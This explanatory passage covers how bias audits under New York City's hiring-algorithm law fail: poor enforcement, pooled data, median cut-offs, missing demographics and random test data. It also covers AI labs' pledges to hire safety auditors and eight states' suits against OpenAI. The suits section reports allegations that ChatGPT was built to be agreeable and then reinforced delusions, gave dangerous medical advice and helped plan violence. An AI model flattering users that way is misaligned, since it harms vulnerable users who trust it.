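Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, whereas a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants bring a much more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the 2023 audits were below 0.8, although people in the industry said that many tools on the market fall below that level.

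Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because a single audit can contain more than a dozen ratios, and ratios for small groups can fall below 0.8 by chance. In hundreds of hours of searching, the researchers found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies.

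### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported on how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and received very few. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to 311, the city's helpline, never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

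The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one instance of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. One company may account for several of these. Because all 32 companies had published an audit, the comparison excludes employers that posted none, where the more serious violations may be.

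The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, help from the city's technology office and closer checks of published audits. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. This position is weak because most of the test calls had been misrouted and applicants seldom know that a tool has scored them.

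Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt report the Comptroller's finding that it may do so but rarely does. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. Connecticut modeled its law on New York's audit law but left out the audits. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that from October 2027, Connecticut employers will have to notify applicants and employees about such tools, and courts may consider evidence of bias testing in discrimination cases.

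### How an unfair system can pass

Local Law 144 allows an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide a gap at one of them. The same could happen if the lender's supplier combined its results with those of a second lender.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender | 6,080 of 8,000 | 1,008 of 2,000 | 0.66 |
| Second lender | 6,000 of 10,000 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 1.00 |
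| Both together | 12,080 of 18,000 | 7,008 of 12,000 | 0.87 |

Both lenders could then publish a ratio of 0.87. The pymetrics records show the same effect in real hiring. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Yet about 26% of applications from Black applicants were for positions where the software had an adverse impact on them. Under US guidelines, discrimination is assessed job by job, so the figures for each position are the relevant ones. Only 40% of applicants had given their race, which makes all of the hiring figures less certain.

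The median can also be a misleading cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.54.

Missing data on race or sex can have an even larger effect, and 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected lacked some. They calculated how far the results could change if everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

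selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

Here x is the number of people whose group is unknown, and the other two counts are for known members of the group. If a tool selects 90 of 200 known members of group B and half of group A, group B's ratio is 0.9. If another 100 applicants of unknown group all belonged to group B, its true rate could be from 30% (if none were selected) to 63% (if all were), and its ratio from 0.6 to 1.27. In the published audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this extreme assumption. When the researchers assumed that the missing applicants were divided among groups like the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

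The law permits "test data" in place of data from real applicants when an employer has too few real cases, and 16% of the audit reports used test data. In at least one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will usually produce similar rates for every group, whatever the real tool does.

Finally, an audit describes one period. If the lender passed an audit in January, introduced the weekly-pay fault in March and fixed it six weeks later, a test the next January would not detect it. Even an audit of the whole year's decisions would show only a small difference, with group B's approval rate at 49.3% instead of 50.4%. Employers also don't always repeat their audits. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse the earlier data.

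### What audits still achieve

Defenders of audits can reply that most of these faults were found because the law made employers publish audit results. The Comptroller's staff could check 32 companies, and researchers could compare 116 audits, only because the results were public. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, the court let the company withhold its own bias tests. The law also changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City, though this helps applicants only if the people who replaced the software are fairer.

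Many critics want audits made stricter, not abolished. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues for testing systems against criteria set in advance, as financial auditors do, so that auditors must reach conclusions others can check. At present, auditors can set their own standards. One gave tools "passes" even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool. They recommend a central public register, wider access for auditors, results at the cut-offs employers actually use, and penalties for missing reports.

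The lender could follow most of this advice voluntarily. It could let its regulator or a consumer group choose the auditor, agree beforehand to publish the result, and provide records of the lender's own applicants instead of the supplier's pooled records.

### Auditors for AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors for a different purpose, checking the safety of their AI models. The voluntary accord they signed with the White House in September 2026 contained no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines that the White House published on December 3.

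| Deadline | Each company's commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | try to convene an independent committee of its board, which would check whether the company is complying |

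The commitments don't specify when the auditors must finish, what access they will get, who may serve as one, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The standards due in January are the companies' own, and the auditors are due a month earlier, so an auditor could end up checking whether a company meets rules it wrote for itself. Such an audit could still be useful if the rules are specific and the auditor can inspect the models and question staff, but so far the public has little basis for judging either. The list also doesn't mention fairness between groups of users.

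### The states' suits against OpenAI

Courts can act without an audit, but usually only after someone has been hurt. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe the suits as coordinated, with the same lawyers and long identical passages, so the eight complaints are not independent investigations that reached the same conclusion.

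Eight states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. They also accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was harming children. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) compares the lawsuit to the consumer protection claims that won $942 million from Meta. Using this kind of law let the states sue without waiting for AI rules like Colorado's, which that state's attorney general cannot enforce until January.

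OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. In August it introduced a version for teenagers. The company acknowledges that no system can be perfect and says it wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It also told reporters it would keep improving its protections for children, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

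No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations. If the cases proceed, the states can demand internal documents and question OpenAI's staff under oath, which is more access than most paid auditors get. They could then find out what the company knew about these risks before release and who decided that the product was ready.
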